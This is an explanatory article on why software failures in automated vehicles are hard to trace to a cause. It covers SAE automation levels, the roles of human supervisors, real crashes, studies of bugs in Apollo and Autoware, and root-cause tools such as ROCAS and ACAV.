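# Software failures in automated vehicles: why their causes are hard to diagnose and how human operators lose control

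## What does the software do, and what is the human there for?

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck in which software does some or all of the driving. In many, a person sits behind the wheel and must watch the road the whole time. In others the driver's seat is empty, and a few have no steering wheel. The software makes mistakes in all of them. Engineers may be unable to tell which part of the software caused a mistake, because there may be no clear cause to find. A person who is supposed to catch the mistake may not be ready.

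### From camera image to steering command

A car comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped half in the lane, and a cyclist is about to pull out around the van. Many automated driving systems deal with this through a chain of separate programs, or modules. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) describes four: perception, localisation, planning and control. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) also counts prediction as a module.

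Perception combines data from cameras and other sensors, often including lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It produces a description of the scene, such as a stationary van, a cyclist moving at a certain speed, and free road beyond. Localisation works out where the car is, often using a detailed map. Prediction forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds. In this scene, the van will probably stay put and the cyclist will probably swing out. Planning then picks a path and a speed for the next stretch of road, not the route to the destination. Here, the plan is to slow down, let the cyclist clear the van, and then pass. Control turns the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

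The software then repeats this whole sequence. Shaw and colleagues point out that it may run each module hundreds or thousands of times in a single encounter, and that each command changes what the sensors pick up next. If the car brakes slightly late, the next camera image shows the van slightly closer, and every module then works from that image. Shaw and colleagues regard this loop between the car and its surroundings as a key obstacle to finding the root cause of a failure.

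Still, a chain of modules lets an engineer look for a fault by checking each output in turn. The engineer can check whether perception reported the cyclist, then whether prediction forecast that the cyclist would go straight on. The engineer can also replace one module without rebuilding the rest. The drawback is that the modules may not fit together well. Developers may tune perception to score well on detection measures that have little to do with good planning, and prediction may supply forecasts that the planner cannot use. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as the problem that end-to-end systems emerged to solve.

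In an end-to-end system, one learned model, or a chain of models trained together, turns sensor data into a driving plan. These systems vary a lot in how much of the old pipeline they keep. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes a minimal version called conditional imitation learning (CIL), which maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command (e.g. "turn left") directly to a driving action, without producing a list of objects in between. Other end-to-end models also learn side tasks such as detecting objects or estimating depth, partly so that people can interpret what the models do.

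The survey applies "end-to-end" to any system whose learned parts and training goals revolve around the final driving behaviour, and it disputes the idea that the term means "without structure". Shaw and colleagues, however, call end-to-end systems black boxes and leave them out of their study because many debugging techniques need access to internal modules. The two views are compatible. A model with side tasks gives an engineer an object list, but the list alone doesn't prove that the driving plan depended on it.

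### Who must notice that something is wrong?

SAE International, an engineering association, sets out the usual scale for driving automation in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). For catching errors, it is more useful to ask who has to notice trouble at each of the scale's six levels than to read the levels as a score for how advanced a car is, as people often do.

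| SAE level | What the system does while engaged | Who must notice trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment (emergency braking, for example) | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and may call on the driver to take over | The system; the driver must respond to its request |
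| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and must cope if something goes wrong | The system |
| 5 | Does all the driving under all conditions | The system |

The big step is from Level 2 to Level 3. Up to Level 2 the person is driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", according to the SAE chart printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a plainer test, under which anyone who is supposed to pay attention is still driving. From Level 3 upwards the standard uses the term automated driving system, or ADS.

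The "set conditions" in the table are called the operational design domain, which is the combination of roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which a system is designed to work. SAE International's chart (2021) specifies that Level 3 and Level 4 features will not operate unless all the required conditions are met. The domain can be very small. BMW's Level 3 option for its 7 Series worked only at speeds up to 60 km/h, and not in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026).

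Under the standard, a level applies to whichever feature is engaged at the moment, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. The level describes the role that the design assigns to a person, regardless of what that person actually does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The levels therefore specify who is supposed to notice a problem, but finding out whether anyone does requires empirical evidence.

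### Four jobs for a person

A driver who supervises partial automation must monitor the surroundings and detect both hazards and failures of the automation, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The system may not alert the driver when they need to act. BlueCruise, the Ford system in that report, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways but requires them to keep their eyes on the road. A driver in this position can drift out of the loop, which means they are neither controlling the car nor following the traffic well enough to take over at once.

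A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away from the road. Drivers using Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in the United States could play games or watch videos on the central display, but could not nap, as Thubron reported in *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles*. They had to answer a take-over request, the signal that asks the driver to resume control. Under an earlier edition of the standard, SAE International (2016), the system continues driving for "at least several seconds" after making the request. In that time, the driver has to put down the game, work out what is going on and act.

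A safety driver is a trained person on board a test vehicle. The ADS does all the driving, but the safety driver is there because its developers or the regulator do not yet trust it to drive alone. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* describes the work as watching for problems during the ride and intervening when necessary. In practice, this is close to supervising partial automation, except that watching is the safety driver's job.

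The remote assistant works away from the vehicle. When a driverless vehicle meets a situation that its software cannot resolve, this person can advise it where to go, but does not take over the driving. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that the purpose is to keep the trip going. If a person at a distance takes over the whole driving task, SAE calls it remote driving and does not count it as automated driving. If help is slow to arrive, a Level 4 vehicle must still be able to bring itself to a stable stop, which the standard calls a minimal risk condition.

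A supervising driver or a safety driver has to spot errors that the car may not flag. A Level 3 driver or a remote assistant mostly waits for the software to request help. This works only if the software detects that it needs help, which it does not always do.

### Limits that the car announces and failures that it misses

Suppose a car is steering itself along a highway at dusk, in heavy rain, and water covers the lane markings. According to the NTSB, BlueCruise needs visible markings on both sides of the lane to switch on and stay on. A car with such a rule can sound a chime, show a message and return the steering to the driver. In an announced system limit like this one, the software detects that the car has reached the limit of what it was designed to handle and alerts the driver. The software has worked as it should, even though the handover may be unpleasant, particularly on a bend.

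The car then reaches a stretch where a road crew has shifted the lanes without fully removing the old lines. On the wet road, an old line reflects the headlights more brightly than the new one, and the perception software classifies it as the edge of the lane. Any check for markings on both sides still passes, so the dashboard icon stays lit while the car drifts towards the vehicle beside it.

The drift is a failure, meaning that the vehicle did not behave as it should have. Its cause is a fault, a defect or shortfall in the software that can lead to a failure. In this case, the developers might have trained the perception model on too few examples of badly erased lines. The failure is silent because the system still shows that it is active and gives no warning, so the driver can notice the problem only by watching the road.

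Both kinds of event can occur on one drive. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes a test of a pre-release hands-free system on a highway near San Francisco. The car repeatedly prompted the reviewer to put their hands on the wheel when little was happening, which was a nuisance. It also failed to detect a car approaching fast in the left lane and began to move into its path. The reviewer had to grab the wheel, which required already watching the traffic.

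Some cases fall between the two, because a manufacturer can know about a limit that the car never signals, which the driver cannot tell apart from a silent failure. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, even when the sensors detect them. The company was worried that the software might mistake an overpass for a stopped car and brake hard in fast traffic. The NTSB found that the owner's manual did not specifically mention this cut-off.

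In February 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a Honda that was stationary in its lane, killing the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Mach-E gave no alert and did not brake. Its cruise control was designed not to respond to stationary vehicles at that speed. Its automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was on but had not detected a hazard. The Mach-E's driver spent most of those five seconds looking at the central screen. The failure to brake therefore involved a deliberate design choice, a detection failure and an inattentive driver, and someone who saw only the collision could not have distinguished these causes.

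### What is on the road in late 2026

Most of the activity is at the two ends of the automation scale, in cars that a driver must supervise and in driverless taxis.

Partial automation is spreading from highways into cities. Mercedes-Benz's newest system takes an address and handles lane changes, merges and turns at intersections on the way, while the driver watches. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* reported that selected owners in California were due to get it in December 2026 and the rest of the United States in spring 2027. Global Times' *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China* reported that Tesla's assisted-driving package for China, which appeared on the company's website in early December, is also Level 2 and requires supervision.

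Two German carmakers have pulled back from Level 3, while China has begun to allow its sale. BMW dropped its system because too few customers bought it. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class, and its technology chief has conceded that the system came too early and worked in too few conditions to be of much use, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Both companies say they may return to Level 3. China approved its first two Level 3 models for sale in December 2025, limiting one to 50 km/h and the other to 80 km/h, both on designated roads, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*. Faster systems are also being tested, and BYD has a permit for trials at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

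Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in some places. Alphabet's Waymo reached 14 US cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla carries the public in Austin and Dallas in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*). Its robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still each carry a safety driver, which *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (UA.News) attributes to California's rules.

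## Why can one failure have several possible causes?

An automated driving system is driving a car at 72 km/h on a straight road. Another car has broken down in the lane ahead and is stopped at a slight angle with its lights off. The automated car hits it without braking. The automated car's software has the usual chain of modules, and at least three quite different faults could cause this crash.

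The perception system may have missed the stopped car. Perhaps the training images included few unlit cars at that angle, so the detection network scores this one just below the threshold for reporting an object. The planner then receives data showing an empty lane and, correctly for that input, holds its speed.

Another possibility is that perception reports the stopped car but the planner discards it. Planners have to discard some objects because sensors detect many that don't matter, such as overhead signs and cars parked off the road, and braking hard for each one would cause crashes. In this case, the map is half a metre out, so the planner's filter treats the stopped car as parked on the hard shoulder.

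Perception and planning could also both work, but a control module loaded with the settings for a different vehicle could convert the planner's request for full braking into a brake command close to zero.

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) lists several possible causes of a real collision with a pedestrian: the vehicle may have failed to detect the pedestrian, disregarded their movement, planned too aggressively or issued a faulty control command. A witness on the pavement would see the same event in each case, a dashcam in the car behind would record the same footage, and the damage and impact speed would match. Telling these causes apart takes records from inside the vehicle, and even those can be consistent with more than one explanation.

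### Errors that spread between modules

*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that kept a car from overtaking in Apollo, the open-source driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. The vehicle ahead was almost stationary and there was enough room to pass, but the Apollo car stayed behind it. An observer would have suspected the planner, because overtaking is a planning task.

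The planner responded appropriately to a bad forecast. The prediction module had forecast that the other vehicle would move into the path that the Apollo car needed. The error came from a filter in that module, which was meant to keep the car from being too cautious by removing forecasts of nearby vehicles changing lanes. The filter did not check whether a forecast involved a lane change, so it also removed good forecasts in which the other vehicle kept to its lane. The later steps had to choose from the remaining forecasts, which made the car too cautious.

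Knowing that prediction was at fault still would not have shown where in the module the error was. According to Zheng and colleagues, Apollo's prediction module has more than 29,000 lines of code and hundreds of functional steps.

When an error travels like this, several modules may look abnormal in the records even though only one of them may contain the fault. Zheng and colleagues sort these abnormalities into four kinds. A source fault starts the failure. A propagated effect is a bad output caused by a bad input. A compensatory response is unusual behaviour that makes up for an earlier error, such as a sudden swerve around an object that perception reported late. An incidental anomaly is unrelated to the failure. The earliest abnormality in the log isn't necessarily the source fault, because it could be incidental.

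Scoring each module separately may not show which one caused a failure. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for generating tests aimed at particular modules, measures planning errors by how close the car comes to a collision, but errors in perception and prediction distort that measure. It measures control errors by comparing the car's movement with the planned movement, so a controller that follows a bad plan exactly still scores well.

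### Small errors in a closed loop

Now suppose that perception does detect the stopped car, but slightly late. At 72 km/h, the car covers 20 metres a second. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 33 metres to stop. If it starts to brake only 25 metres away, it hits the stopped car at 36 km/h. A delay of about 0.4 seconds accounts for the missing 8 metres.

A module that runs ten times a second completes about four cycles in that time. The delay might consist of two cycles in which the detector lost a distant, unlit object, one in which the planner waited for confirmation before braking hard, and one in which the control module was still building up brake pressure. An engineer who looked at any one of these outputs alone would probably accept it, because detectors routinely lose distant objects for a moment and waiting for confirmation prevents false alarms. The run as a whole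 is clearly wrong, but an engineer may not be able to trace the error to a single module call.

The car's movements also affect what its sensors record next, which makes the log harder to interpret. Once the car has missed its chance to brake in time, it is 8 metres further on than it should be, and every later camera image is taken from the wrong position. The planner then faces a situation that a correctly working car would never have been in. It may choose an emergency swerve, which looks alarming in the log but may be the best option left. Engineers cannot tell from the log what the planner would have done with a timely detection, because the car would have slowed down and its sensors would have recorded different images.

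The volume of data also makes diagnosis harder. According to Wan and colleagues, each component in Apollo usually runs at least 10 times a second and some run 100 times, so the modules can exchange more than 100 messages a second. One planning message may contain over a thousand numbers.

In ordinary software, programmers can often find a fault by looking for code that runs mostly in failed tests and not in successful ones. Shaw and colleagues explain that this works badly for automated vehicles because most modules run in every driving scenario, so the traces of failed and successful runs both cover a large part of the source code. A failed test also rarely halts the program at the point of failure. In a 30-second test at 10 cycles a second, the perception module produces 300 outputs, but the engineer gets only one pass-or-fail result for the whole drive, which doesn't show which outputs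 contributed to a failure.

### Timing faults and runs that do not repeat

An automated car can fail even when every module computes the right answer, if one answer arrives late. Suppose a busy processor causes a 150-millisecond delay in the message that gives the distance to the stopped car. The automated car moves 3 metres in that time, so the planner uses a distance that was correct when perception measured it but is now 3 metres too long. If an engineer later feeds the recorded inputs to each module separately, with no other programs competing for the processor, every module passes.

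Engineers can try to find the cause by repeating the whole run, but on a road nobody can recreate the same traffic, light and wet patches. Even in a simulator, repeating a test with the same starting values often gives a different result, though in principle it shouldn't. Engineers call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed anything. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible sources of this variation, including the physics engine, rounding in floating-point arithmetic, the order in which the computer schedules events, the varying run time of a neural network, and delays in messages between programs.

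Estimates of how common flaky driving tests are differ widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found one-third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, to be potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) puts the figure at 1% to 5%, depending on what counts as a failed test. Neither figure is a general rate, because they come from different test set-ups and "potentially flaky" is a looser standard. Switching simulators does not resolve the uncertainty, since *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that the same scenario can also give different results on different simulators.

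Flakiness undermines the simplest kind of diagnosis, in which an engineer replaces a suspect part and checks whether the failure goes away. Suppose a test fails on one run in three, and the engineer replaces the planner and then sees no failure in three runs. Even if the planner had nothing to do with the failure, three clean runs would still occur about 30% of the time. The engineer would need eight clean runs in a row to bring that chance below 5%, assuming that the runs are independent and that the engineer already knew the failure rate.

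### Learned components

A programmer could fix Apollo's prediction filter by adding the missing check at a particular line. A neural network has no such line, because its behaviour comes from a large set of numerical weights that training has adjusted together, and nobody wrote any of them to recognise unlit cars. MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, a 2016 article, said that when a network misrecognises an object, it may be hard, though not impossible, to know which feature of the image led to the error. Karl Iagnemma, who then ran an automated-taxi start-up, told the magazine that an end-to-end system would be a "fairly inscrutable function". The side tasks in newer end-to-end models only partly reduce this difficulty.

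Most systems mix learned parts with ordinary code, which makes it harder to tell what caused a failure. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from LAV, an open-source driving system that won a simulated driving competition in 2021. In a simulated roundabout, the LAV car made an unnecessary emergency stop, which could have led to a rear-end collision on a real road. One of its neural networks uses the image from a telephoto camera to estimate the probability that the car should brake for a red light or a hazard. This estimate is normally close to zero when no light is red, but a red truck seen from a certain angle looked enough like a red traffic light to raise it to around 0.2. A separate line of code applies the brakes fully whenever the estimate is above 0.1.

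Feng and colleagues found that the car drove through normally when they either removed the truck from the simulation or left it in place and raised the threshold to 0.5. They classify the truck as the trigger and the threshold as the misconfiguration. Someone else could reasonably blame the network, since it confused a truck with a traffic light. The threshold is easier to change, but a value of 0.5 would also make the car ignore a real red light that the network scored at 0.4. The replay therefore shows that raising the threshold was one way to prevent the failure, but not that the threshold was the fault.

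To correct the network itself, engineers would have to collect more images of red trucks and retrain it. Retraining changes weights the network uses for every image, so its outputs may also change in scenes unrelated to the failure.

Feng and colleagues counted more than 1,100 settings like LAV's threshold in Apollo. Many of them, such as the distance to keep from an obstacle, reflect judgements about how a car should drive, so they can be wrong even when typed correctly.

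### Software that does what it was built to do

The planner in the opening example might also have been designed to discard stopped cars, much as the cruise control in Ford's Mach-E ignored stationary vehicles at high speed. A programmer who compares such a planner with its specification will find that they match. The fault is in the specification, which either contains a bad rule or lacks a necessary requirement.

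Two international standards divide hazards roughly by whether a system has malfunctioned. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a failed memory chip or a program that departs from its specification. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. The specification may be inadequate for some situation on the road, or a sensor or algorithm may work as designed but perform too poorly in that situation. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

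In the stopped-car example, brake settings for the wrong vehicle are a malfunction, which ISO 26262 covers. A detection network that runs as its developers built it but scores the unlit car too low has a performance limitation, which ISO 21448 covers. ISO 21448 also covers a deliberate rule to ignore stationary objects at speed, if the rule is unsafe on the roads where the automated vehicle drives. The planner's filter could fall under either standard, depending on why it removed the car. If the specification requires the filter to allow for a map error of one metre and the code doesn't do so, the failure is a malfunction. If the specification doesn't cover map errors, it is an insufficiency. The code, the crash and the log could be identical in both cases.

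The remedy depends on whether the failure came from a malfunction or an insufficiency. A malfunction calls for a repair that brings the system back to its specification, while an insufficiency calls for changing the specification, improving the sensor or algorithm, or narrowing the operational design domain, for example by keeping the car off unlit fast roads at night. Telling the two apart requires a specification good enough to compare the software with. Zheng and colleagues note that industrial documentation is often incomplete, fragmented or outdated. In such cases, even the developers may be unable to tell whether a behaviour was intended.

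### What two early studies counted

*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examined how often each kind of cause occurs in Apollo and Autoware, the two leading open-source driving systems. It covered the period up to July 2019 and used bug fixes that the developers had accepted into the code. Two researchers independently classified each one. The study identified 499 bugs with 13 root causes. The table lists the main causes, together with the 42 bugs that appeared as speed-control errors, the category closest to a car that does not brake.

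| Root cause | All bugs | Share of all bugs | Speed-control bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect algorithm implementation | 139 | 27.9% | 15 |
| Incorrect configuration | 136 | 27.3% | 3 |
| Incorrect documentation | 49 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Incorrect assignment of a variable | 47 | 9.4% | 6 |
| Incorrect condition logic | 30 | 6.0% | 8 |
| Incorrect numerical computation | 29 | 5.8% | 4 |
| Missing condition check | 20 | 4.0% | 4 |
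| Memory misuse | 15 | 3.0% | 1 |
| Concurrency (programs running at once) | 6 | 1.2% | 1 |
| Four remaining categories | 28 | 5.6% | 0 |

The last column is the best direct evidence that one failure can have several possible causes. The 42 bugs that made the vehicle's speed wrong had eight different root causes and were in 9 of the 18 software components that Garcia and colleagues distinguish. The planning component contained 29 of them, so an engineer who knew only that the speed was wrong would do best to look there first, but the bug would be elsewhere almost a third of the time. Only two were in the control component, which issues the speed commands.

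In this study, "configuration" mostly refers to files for building and installing the software, rather than driving settings such as braking thresholds. Of the 136 configuration bugs, 79 prevented the software from building or installing properly. Overall, only 140 of the 499 bugs directly affected driving.

Garcia and colleagues could count only bugs that somebody had found and fixed, so their data leave out failures whose cause nobody could identify. This selection effect may partly explain why the table contains so few concurrency bugs, which depend on timing and are hard to reproduce.

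The other study, *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, presented by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues at the 2018 DSN conference on dependable computing, analysed 5,328 disengagements that companies testing automated cars had reported to California between September 2014 and November 2016. A disengagement is a switch of control from the software to the safety driver, started by either the car or the driver. The researchers used a program to assign causes from keywords in the companies' own descriptions. They attributed about 44% of disengagements to perception, about 20% to planning and control, and about 33.6% to the computing system, which includes frozen programs and hardware faults. They excluded Tesla from these shares because nearly all its entries had no identifiable cause.

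These numbers are less reliable than they look. Besides Tesla, the paper's breakdown by company covers only Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo, which together reported 1,431 disengagements. Recalculating from those four gives nearly the same split (43%, 22% and 33%), which suggests that the headline shares are based on about a quarter of the data. The four companies also differ widely, with computing-system faults making up 83% of Volkswagen's disengagements and 12% of Delphi's. All of Volkswagen's disengagements were automatic, and a car can detect a frozen program far more easily than an object that its perception has missed, so the companies were probably logging different kinds of events.

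Banerjee and colleagues also define perception failures broadly, including undetected roadworks, cyclists, emergency vehicles and bad weather. The keywords often describe what the driver noticed. In one entry, Nissan wrote that the car "didn't see the lead vehicle". The program classified this as a perception failure, but the driver would have noticed much the same thing if the car had detected the vehicle and its planner had discarded it. For one collision involving a Waymo car, the paper gives the logged cause as either a recklessly behaving road user or an incorrect behaviour prediction, so the collision could be attributed to another person or to the car's software.

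The studies disagree about which part of the software causes the most problems. Planning had the most open-source bugs, with 135 against 83 for perception, while perception caused the most problems on Californian roads. The studies counted different things, which may be enough to explain the difference. A weakness in a detection network shows up often on the road, but developers may deal with it by retraining the network, which may not leave a bug fix in the code.

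### How far this carries over to today's commercial systems

Both studies are dated. Open-source code from 2019 cannot show how often a current robotaxi's networks fail, because companies keep their code, training data and settings private, and many systems have moved from hand-written rules towards learned models. The Californian reports describe prototypes from a decade ago with a safety driver on board. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and He, 2025) extended the bug research to 1,331 fixes, but again in Apollo and Autoware. The percentages do not apply to current vehicles, but the finding that one symptom can have many causes still does, because it follows from the way modular software fits together.

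Evidence from commercial systems is scarce, but *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) covers the driverless mining trucks that Volvo Autonomous Solutions operates at customer sites in Europe. A typical incident report there states only that a truck stopped unexpectedly or would not change state. Several explanations often fit these first symptoms. The cause may be the driving software, a sensor, a delay between modules, a bad configuration value or an outside service.

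One evaluation used 12 past incidents that developers had already fixed. An AI tool proposed causes for each, and two human experts compared its three best proposals with the known fix. One expert accepted at least one proposal in nine incidents, and the other in only four. In three incidents, the tool found the right place in the code, but neither expert accepted its explanation. Even though the experts knew the fix, they disagreed about what counted as explaining the failure. The sample was small and came from one company, and the experts were judging a machine's proposals rather than each other's.

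## How do engineers trace a failure to its cause?

When an engineer suspects that one module caused a crash, the most direct check is to correct that module's output and run the scene again. If the car no longer crashes, the crash depended on the wrong output. If it still crashes, something else was enough to cause the crash. This is a counterfactual test because it compares what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different.

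### Correcting one module at a time

To diagnose the crash into the unlit car that had broken down in the lane, the engineer can't simply delete perception's messages, because the planner needs them as input and would stop working. Wan and colleagues solve this problem with what they call idealised component substitutes. A simulator holds the exact position and speed of every object in the scene, so it can supply the output that a faultless perception module would have produced. The engineer rebuilds the scene in the simulator, feeds this output to the planner, leaves the other modules alone and checks whether the car brakes.

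The engineer then restores the original perception module and repeats the test with a corrected planner, then with a corrected control module. In this example, each corrected module has to work from the input it actually receives, because a planner with access to the true scene would avoid the stopped car even if the original planner had worked properly, and the engineer would wrongly blame the planner.

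The table gives the result of each test for three single faults and for one pair.

| What is actually wrong | Perception corrected | Planner corrected | Control corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception misses the stopped car | No crash | Crash | Crash |
| The planner discards the stopped car | Crash | No crash | Crash |
| Control barely applies the brakes | Crash | Crash | No crash |
| Perception misses the car and control barely brakes | Crash | Crash | Crash |

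A single fault leaves a clear trace, but in the last row either fault alone is enough to cause the crash. When only perception is corrected, the planner requests full braking but control delivers almost none. Correcting only control makes the brakes work, but the planner still receives data showing an empty lane and never requests braking. An engineer who relied on these tests would wrongly rule out both modules. The crash disappears only when the engineer corrects both at once, and trying every combination of five modules takes 31 runs instead of five.

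Faults that cause a crash only in combination mislead engineers in the opposite way. Suppose perception detects the stopped car slightly late and the brakes are slightly weak, but the automated vehicle would have stopped in time with either problem alone. Correcting either one prevents the crash, so the engineer may blame whichever they tried first and leave the other uncorrected.

Wan and colleagues illustrate their approach with the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The internal records showed that the software had detected her and that the vehicle had followed its planned path, which ruled out some explanations. They also showed that the software had wrongly predicted her movement, but not where the error began. The prediction module might have been faulty, or it might have received bad input, because the perception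 system kept changing its classification of her and each change cleared her tracking history. Rerunning the scene with a correct, stable classification would help to distinguish between these two possibilities.

The method of Wan and colleagues identified the right module and message for every real bug tested from open-source driving software. It also narrowed the search to the one correct message within 20 minutes for more than 98% of the faults that the researchers had planted.

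### Several faults inside perception

*Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, a 2025 security conference paper by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, argues that this approach struggles when modules depend on each other in complicated ways. Their own method covers only perception systems that combine several sensors. Such a system typically has about ten smaller modules, which detect objects in camera images, group laser points, merge the results and track each object over time.

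The program first compares every module's output with the true scene. It records four kinds of error: a missing object, an object that doesn't exist, a wrong class (e.g. "truck" for "pedestrian"), and a position, size or speed that is too far from the true value. Many of these errors result from earlier ones. For example, a tracker can't follow a car that no detector reported. The program uses a diagram of how the modules connect to choose those that may have caused the failure. It replaces their outputs with correct ones, checks whether the failure goes away, and rules out branches of the diagram where the correction makes no difference.

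This method can handle the case in the last row of the table because it keeps searching until it has corrected every fault that could cause the failure on its own. It does not cover faults that cause a failure only in combination. Wang and colleagues say they found no such case among the faults reported to the Autoware Foundation, and they leave the problem to future research. This may be partly because a bug report usually describes only one problem.

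On real problems from Autoware's public records, the method reached an F1 score of 95.39%, which combines the share of named causes that were right with the share of true causes that the method named. On planted faults, it found 89.83% of the causes. In this study, a "failure" is a wrong result at the end of perception, whether or not it leads to a crash.

### Keeping the re-run comparable

When engineers correct a suspected fault and re-run the drive in a simulator, the result can change for reasons unrelated to that fault. Simulators vary from run to run, and the correction also changes the drive. A car with flawless perception might slow down for another vehicle early on and reach a broken-down car a few seconds later, when the next lane is free. The car would avoid the crash, but the engineer would learn little about why the original car failed to brake.

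Feng and colleagues built safeguards against both problems into ROCAS, the tool that traced an emergency stop to a red truck and a braking threshold. They accept a change to the software's settings only if the car follows nearly the same path as before until shortly before the accident. Without this rule, settings that kept the car parked would count as a fix for any crash. To allow for random variation, they compare the first few seconds of the two runs, which should match, and treat any differences there as noise.

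ROCAS first rebuilds the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the vehicles. It then changes the surroundings as little as possible, for example by moving another car slightly, until the accident no longer happens. This identifies the object that triggered the accident and produces a very similar run without an accident. ROCAS compares the messages between modules in the two runs and finds the earliest module whose output differs by more than noise. It then restores the original surroundings and changes only that module's settings until the accident no longer happens.

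In one type of accident, Apollo treated a slowly moving car as stationary and hit it. In Feng and colleagues' example, the other car was travelling at 0.98 metres a second, and Apollo treated anything slower than 0.99 as stationary. The accident no longer happened when the other car moved at 1.2 metres a second, or when ROCAS lowered the threshold to 0.50.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, taken from earlier research. It found a setting responsible for the accident in 10 of the types. In one of the remaining types, another vehicle hit the side or rear of the stationary automated car. In the other, the automated car hit a kerb or roadside plants because it had no feasible route to its destination. Feng and colleagues attribute both to missing features rather than wrong settings.

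Three types account for 116 of the 144 accidents, so the result is less broad than "10 of 12" suggests. ROCAS searches only among settings, so it can't identify a coding error or a badly trained network as the cause. It took a little over two hours per accident on average. Without the step that singles out one module, the search found no responsible setting within 12 hours.

### Working from the recording alone

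Rebuilding a scene requires a simulator that matches the road, the traffic and the vehicle, and an engineer may have only a recording. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) uses the recording instead of re-running the scene. The recording shows where every vehicle went after each moment before the crash, so a program can take a forecast of another vehicle's movement from three seconds before the crash and compare it with what that vehicle then did.

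ACAV first cuts out the parts of the recording that have no bearing on the accident. It then flags risky moments using rules based on California's driver handbook and traffic laws, such as a rule against overtaking at a junction. At each flagged moment, it works through a fixed series of checks:

- whether the prediction module marked the other vehicle as one to ignore;
- whether it forecast the wrong path for that vehicle;
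- whether the planner made a bad decision, such as overtaking;
- whether the planner chose an unsafe speed;
- whether the car failed to follow a sound plan.

Sun and colleagues ran the program on 110 recordings of simulated crashes involving Apollo, and it identified causal events in 103 of them, or 93.64%. That figure counts every recording in which the program found at least one kind of event, so it is easy to overrate. The program found one kind, a car that did not follow its plan, in all 103 because every accident happened in simulated rain or snow, so this event can't explain why one accident differs from another. The other kinds are more informative, with unsafe speed planning in 67 recordings, wrong path forecasts in 51, vehicles wrongly marked as ignorable in 26 and bad decisions in 17.

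To test ACAV on accidents with known causes, the researchers planted eight faults in Apollo and collected 1,206 accident recordings. ACAV identified the right cause in 96.44% of the accidents due to prediction faults and in 85.73% of those due to planning faults. Where it found several events, the researchers treated one as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others. This rule suits planted faults, which can stay active throughout a drive, such as one that made Apollo ignore every vehicle it detected. The rule could miss a real error that causes an accident but lasts only a fraction of a second.

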